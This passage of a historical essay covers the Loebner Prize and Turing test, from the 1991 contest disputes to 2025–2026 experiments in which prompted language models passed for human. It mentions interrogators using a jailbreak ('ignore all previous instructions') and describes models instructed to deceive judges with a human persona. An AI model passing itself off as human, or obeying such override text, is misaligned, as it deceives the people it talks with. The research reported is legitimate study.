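Dennett agreed that serious laboratories had little reason to enter. He wrote in his book *Brainchildren* that passing the test took "too much Disney and not enough science". Unlike Shieber, he thought a change of rules could fix this. He and Danny Bobrow proposed preliminary technical trials, which Dennett compared to the "school figures" in ice-skating competitions. Programs would have to work out what pronouns referred to, for example, or deal with arguments that left a premise unstated. Only those that did well would go on to converse with the judges.

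A later contest suggests how such trials might have gone. The Winograd Schema Challenge used sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", and asked who "they" were. Changing "feared" to "advocated" changes the answer, so a program should need common sense to get both versions right. Four systems competed in 2016, and the best got 58 per cent of 60 questions right, according to Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*. Cohn recounts in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* that neural language models then reached about 90 per cent on a standard set of these questions, using statistics that the designers had expected to help little. Dennett's trials would have kept out programs like Weintraub's, but the trials might have needed replacing just as quickly.

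Loebner rejected the proposal. Dennett told Salon that he resigned because a chairman has nothing left to do when his carefully considered plan gets no serious discussion. Salon reports that the committee resigned "en masse" shortly after Shieber's paper appeared in the spring of 1994. Epstein and Loebner had stopped speaking to each other some time before. In his foreword to the book by Epstein and colleagues, Dennett later called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of the Turing test.

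In his 2003 letter, by contrast, Loebner said he had left Dennett and the other directors free to run their contests as they saw fit, and had insisted only that there be one every year. The two accounts may be partly compatible. Dennett also complained that Loebner would not consider postponing the contest for a year or so, and if the new trials required a delay, Loebner would have refused for that reason alone. But Dennett says Loebner rejected the rule change itself, which he could have done under the veto he claimed over the rules.

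After the committee left, the contest moved from host to host, and each new committee had to start almost from scratch. The Science Museum in London agreed to hold it for 44 years but withdrew after one contest. By early 2003 the Cambridge Center was offering to return Loebner's $125,000 in prize money, and Loebner was demanding another $250,000 on top of that for his expenses, his time, lost interest and the cost of setting up a new foundation.

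### Minsky's $100

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, wanted the prize to end. In 1995 he noticed that, under its rules, unauthorised use of the term "Loebner Competition" could lead to the prize being revoked. He posted a notice to two internet discussion groups, offering $100 to the first person who got Loebner to revoke "his stupid prize" and spare everyone an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign".

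Loebner reasoned that he would stop the contest only when a program won the grand prize. The winning programmer would then have made him stop, so Minsky, as an honourable man, would have to pay that programmer $100. Loebner concluded that Minsky was a co-sponsor and issued a press release saying so. Minsky could not easily object, because his notice allowed anyone to use the name "Minsky Loebner Prize Revocation Prize" in advertising. He was still threatening legal action over the use of his name when Neil Bishop, who organised the 2002 contest, contacted him. Loebner won the exchange, but it had no bearing on whether the prize was useful.

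### Did researchers dislike being shown up?

Sundman thought the hostility had more to do with embarrassment than with science. Minsky and others had declared thirty years earlier that they would solve artificial intelligence within a decade, and the feeble programs that won the Loebner Prize every year showed how wrong they had been. Sundman told Dennett that Loebner's main mistake was "not belonging to the right club".

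Dennett asked Sundman to imagine a team that had spent years on a program with a real command of language. If the rules did not let judges test entrants hard, a hobbyist's cheap program could beat it, so the team would not enter. Dennett compared this to entering a Ferrari in a race to the bottom of a mountain that the first car to drive off the cliff would win. Sundman later thought that, since a program is not a car, a losing team would risk only embarrassment.

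Dennett's answer fits the 1991 contest well, because the rules protected weak programs from the questions most likely to expose them. It fits the 2003 contest less well, because judges could by then ask about anything, and a program with a real command of language ought to have stood out. Loebner challenged his critics to say how the contest differed from what Turing had described. Sundman's best evidence is that no laboratory came forward to claim the $100,000.

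By that time, however, many researchers were not trying to build such a program. James Moor, the Dartmouth philosopher who organised the 2000 contest, said many worked on projects that had "nothing to do with human linguistic performance". Sundman suspected they had changed their goals because they had failed to meet the old ones. He may have been right about some of them, but Shieber's argument does not depend on its supporters' motives.

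### Shieber's five principles

In January 2015 about 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas, to plan successors to the Turing test. Shieber told Science (2015) that a competition should go well beyond current technology, but not so far that it resembled a prize for space flight in da Vinci's era. The meeting led to a special issue of AI Magazine. Its editors, Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016), wrote in *Beyond the Turing Test* that the test was "highly gameable" in its standard forms. Shieber's article in that issue expanded his two conditions into five principles, which Cohn summarises. The last column of the table applies them to the yearly Loebner award.

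| Principle | What it requires | The yearly Loebner award |
|---|---|---|
| Occasionality | An award only when someone has earned it | Someone won every year |
| Flexibility | Judges apply the spirit of the rules | Weintraub won in 1991 through a loophole |
| Transparency | The public can inspect and replicate the results | The Cambridge Center supplied transcripts, but Weintraub's program was a commercial product |
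| Absoluteness | Entrants must meet a fixed standard | The best entrant won, however poor |
| Reasonableness | A goal beyond current technology, but not impossibly far | The full test was far out of reach in 1991 |

The $100,000 grand prize did better on the first and fourth principles, since Loebner would pay it only to a program that passed the full Turing test. In 2016 Shieber still thought that test unreasonably hard, and he concluded that no prize for general artificial intelligence could satisfy all five principles in the short term.

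That judgement soon became outdated. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) cites work by Jones and Bergen in which GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, passed a version of the test when given suitable instructions. Shieber's broader argument held up better. Large language models came from general research on predicting text, and the Loebner contestants' stored jokes and keyword rules contributed little or nothing to them.

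The contest moved closer to Turing's design in 1995, when the organisers dropped the topic limits. CONVERSE, the 1997 winner, produced strongly opinionated remarks about a couple Bill Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before, according to *Human-Computer Conversation*. The last contest took place in 2019.

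## What Epstein has said since about the contest and the Turing test

Epstein kept writing about the Turing test long after he and Loebner had stopped speaking. AI Magazine published his account of the first contest, "The Quest for the Thinking Computer", in its summer 1992 issue, with a transcript from Weintraub's program. An updated version is the first chapter of the 2009 book by Epstein and colleagues.

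In the essay, Epstein concedes that Weintraub's program may have won for the wrong reasons, but he has very high hopes for future programs. He writes that a computer that passes an unrestricted test will change humankind forever. He predicts that it will give people conversational access to nearly all knowledge, think 24 hours a day, and coordinate events over networks in ways no human could. He calls such machines a new race and "a sentient companion to our own". He asks whether people would have the right to turn one off, whether it should vote and pay taxes, and whether the prize money should go to the programmer or the computer.

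He gives no argument for the step from passing the test to being sentient, and the 1991 contest gave it little support, since stored jokes had been enough to fool half the judges. By September 2007, when he wrote the book's introduction, he was more careful and thought a machine might pass without thinking as people do. If it worked by rules, or had learned and programmed itself, it would be "unlike humans in fundamental ways". He suggested that only a machine that passed by closely copying the brain's processes might leave people no choice but to accept it as a fellow thinker.

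### Arguing with a computer about computers

Epstein ends his 1992 essay by asking doubters to imagine having to argue these questions with a computer. In his 2007 introduction, he develops this into what he calls perhaps "the ultimate Turing Test". A sceptic is debating whether passing the Turing test would mean anything, and discovers that the other party is a computer. The sceptic can then refuse on principle to go on, or reluctantly continue. Epstein says either response settles the question, because the computer has drawn a sceptical human into a conversation about its own intelligence.

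This is a harder test than the one in 1991, when judges had to be natural and keep to a posted topic. A hostile partner on a difficult subject would soon have exhausted Weintraub's stock of jokes. But it is not clear why either choice settles anything. Epstein compares the sceptic who refuses to the judges in *Planet of the Apes*, who will not let a human speak in court because their religion holds that humans cannot talk. Listening to a human would resolve the dispute in the film, but a sceptic about the Turing test can grant that the computer talks well and still deny that this proves it thinks. In a chapter of the same book, the philosopher John Searle holds that nobody can properly infer mental states from behaviour, so seeing more of it would not change his mind.

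### Ivana

A few weeks after finishing the introduction, Epstein published *From Russia, with Love* (2007). In it, he admits that he exchanged affectionate e-mails for nearly four months with a woman he had met through an online dating service before concluding that she was a program.

He calls her Ivana. Her profile had an attractive photograph and placed her near him in California, though she soon admitted to living in Russia. Her English was poor, which he put down to her being foreign. After two months he began to worry, because they had had no phone calls and made no real plan to meet, and she kept writing about her mother and her friends. She ignored his comment about Vladimir Putin's latest crackdown. In January she described a walk in a park in Nizhny Novgorod. Epstein looked up the weather and found it had been 12 degrees Fahrenheit (about −11°C) and snowing heavily. He asked her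 about this and got no answer.

Finally he sent her a line of random keystrokes, signed "With love". She replied with another long letter about her mother.

The judges in 1991 could not have typed nonsense to test the programs, because a rule that Epstein had helped write banned "trickery or guile." Months of ordinary conversation made Epstein suspicious, but he needed a trick to be sure.

Epstein gives two reasons for his mistake. He had wanted to believe that a beautiful young woman cared about him, and the programmer had cleverly lowered his expectations by having Ivana write bad English. Weintraub had used much the same device with his jester. Epstein was fooled even though he knew about the device, had directed the Loebner contest and was editing a 600-page book on the subject. He reported that he and a student, Stephanie Alderson, had begun rating more than 80 online chatbots for "humanness",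 which he said was "largely for my own protection".

Epstein's evidence that Ivana was a program is weaker than he makes it sound. The reply to his gibberish shows that nobody had read the message carefully. A human swindler who sent the same prepared letters to many men would also have ignored the gibberish and the question about the weather. Epstein never found out who was behind the letters. The episode was also not a Turing test, because he did not know there was anything to judge. A judge who is looking for a machine might need only a few minutes to detect a program that fooled an unsuspecting man for four months.

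### Eugene Goostman and the 70 per cent

In June 2014 the organisers of a competition at the Royal Society in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. It convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute chats, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. The organisers wrote in a letter in Communications of the ACM's *Human or Machine?* that the experiment also involved 30 hidden humans and four other programs.

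Epstein wrote a letter to the *Guardian*. The publication list of AIBRT, his research institute, dates it 11 June 2014 and gives its title as "Claims that the Turing test has been passed are nonsense".

Shieber rejected the claim too. He pointed out that the judges had correctly identified the program almost 70 per cent of the time, whereas a program passes only if judges do no better than chance. He also thought five minutes was far too short, particularly as each judge was holding two conversations at once. He recognised ELIZA's methods of keywords, substitutions and vague replies, with a child's imperfect English as the excuse. Two of Goostman's programmers, Eugene Demchenko and Vladimir Veselov, had written a chapter on how to exploit the limitations and personal styles of contest judges for Epstein's 2009 book.

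Fooling a third of the judges slightly exceeds the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast, but the forecast was not a pass mark. In a 2016 BBC interview, Epstein reversed the forecast, saying Turing had predicted that machines would fool people 70 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent was the interrogator's chance of being right. Epstein had quoted the forecast correctly in 2007, so this was probably a slip of memory.

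### Turing tests of language models

Epstein's later work was more about the people doing the judging. He was the guest on TechSequences' *Artificial Intelligence and Sentient bots* (2020), a podcast episode about how bots fool people into thinking they are human. In 2022 he and six co-authors published a large international study of a test for "humanness sensitivity". According to AIBRT's summary, the study found that people are "only dimly aware" of what distinguishes humans from non-humans. AIBRT infers that more humanlike computers will fool them more easily.

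An experiment at the University of California, San Diego, soon gave this some support. Jones and Bergen used Turing's original pairing of a hidden person with a hidden machine in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They gave a fuller account, with a further experiment, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

The interrogator chatted with both partners at once on a split screen, on any subject, for up to five minutes, then said which was human. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the hidden human. The machines were three large language models (GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B) and a version of ELIZA.

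Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background information about the game. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human across 1,023 games.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
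| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed would pick the machine as the human half the time. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do not identify the real human significantly more than half the time. Interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person well over half the time, much more often than a pass requires. LLaMa's pass is less certain, because its score of 45 per cent in 108 games against students is compatible with guessing but also with a true rate of about 36 per cent.

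Turing's forecast of 30 per cent was easier to meet. LLaMa and GPT-4.5 both exceeded it even without the persona, and ELIZA, which Weizenbaum originally wrote about sixty years earlier, came close among the Prolific participants. GPT-4.5 with the persona also exceeded the 70 per cent that Epstein wrongly attributed to Turing.

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with games of 15 minutes, the time Epstein's committee had planned for each terminal in 1991. It had 205 participants and 396 games, and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is the third system they count as reaching at least 50 per cent when suitably prompted. Fifteen minutes still falls short of Epstein's 2007 standard, a conversation "without restrictions of time or topic".

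The San Diego experiments also avoided the matching problem that had led Epstein's committee to abandon Turing's pairing of a human with a machine. They assigned a great many confederates at random, so the differences between dull and lively talkers averaged out. The committee could not have done this with a few confederates in one afternoon.

### What the interrogators tried

Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense or random keystrokes, or tried a "jailbreak", such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. Few people did either, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may simply have been more skilful interrogators. Still, the result agrees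 with Epstein's experience of Ivana, and the 1991 rules would have forbidden both methods.

The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36 to 73 per cent. Like the jester, the Russian girlfriend and the Ukrainian boy, it excuses limited answers, because nobody expects long or learned ones from a shy young person who writes in slang. That cannot fully explain the programs' results, though, because LLaMa had the same persona and did considerably worse, and Weintraub's program finished below both confederates in 1991 despite its whimsy.

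In his 1992 essay, Epstein expected the machine that passed to be an extraordinary companion because it would know so much. He did not foresee that a lack of knowledge could make a partner seem human. In San Diego, some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who picked a partner as human for that reason. Three judges had applied the same reasoning to Cynthia Clay in 1991 and got it wrong. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" rather than intelligence.

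The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that fooling many ordinary people does not mean a machine could fool a trained judge. The experiments do not settle this. Participants who said they knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at spotting them, and expertise in computer science had made no difference among the audience in 1991. But using chatbots often does not teach people how to expose them, and the success of the more unusual questions suggests that training could help.

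### The forecasts

| Forecast | Made by | Year | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system will pass the test | The organisers | 1991 | 2001 to 2011 | GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 |
| There will be an unrestricted contest | Epstein | 1992 | 1995 to 1997 | It took place in 1995 |
| Machines will far surpass human intelligence | Epstein | 2007 | About 2032 | Still open |

The first forecast, which Shieber quotes as an example of overselling, was at least 14 years too early. It also seems inconsistent with the more accurate view that most of the committee held privately. Epstein writes in his essay that they expected programs to be "trounced" in an open test, "perhaps for decades to come".

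Epstein was right about the date of the unrestricted contest, but the committee's plan, as Discover described it, was to hold the $100,000 contest when computers were ready for it. By 1995 the committee had resigned, and the new organisers dropped the topic rule although the programs were nowhere near ready.

In 2007 Epstein predicted that machines with "cognitive powers that far surpass our own" would arrive "probably within the next 25 years". He imagined a self-aware intelligence that, within milliseconds of coming into existence, would copy itself across the internet, which he called the "Inter-nest". He saw three ways to build one. Programmers might discover the rules that underlie intelligence, which he thought unlikely. They might build machines that learn, which he thought very possible. Or they might scan and emulate a human brain, which he called inevitable. The models that passed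 in San Diego were built the second way, learning to produce language from statistical patterns in text and from feedback. By the reasoning in his introduction, they can pass for human without thinking as humans do.
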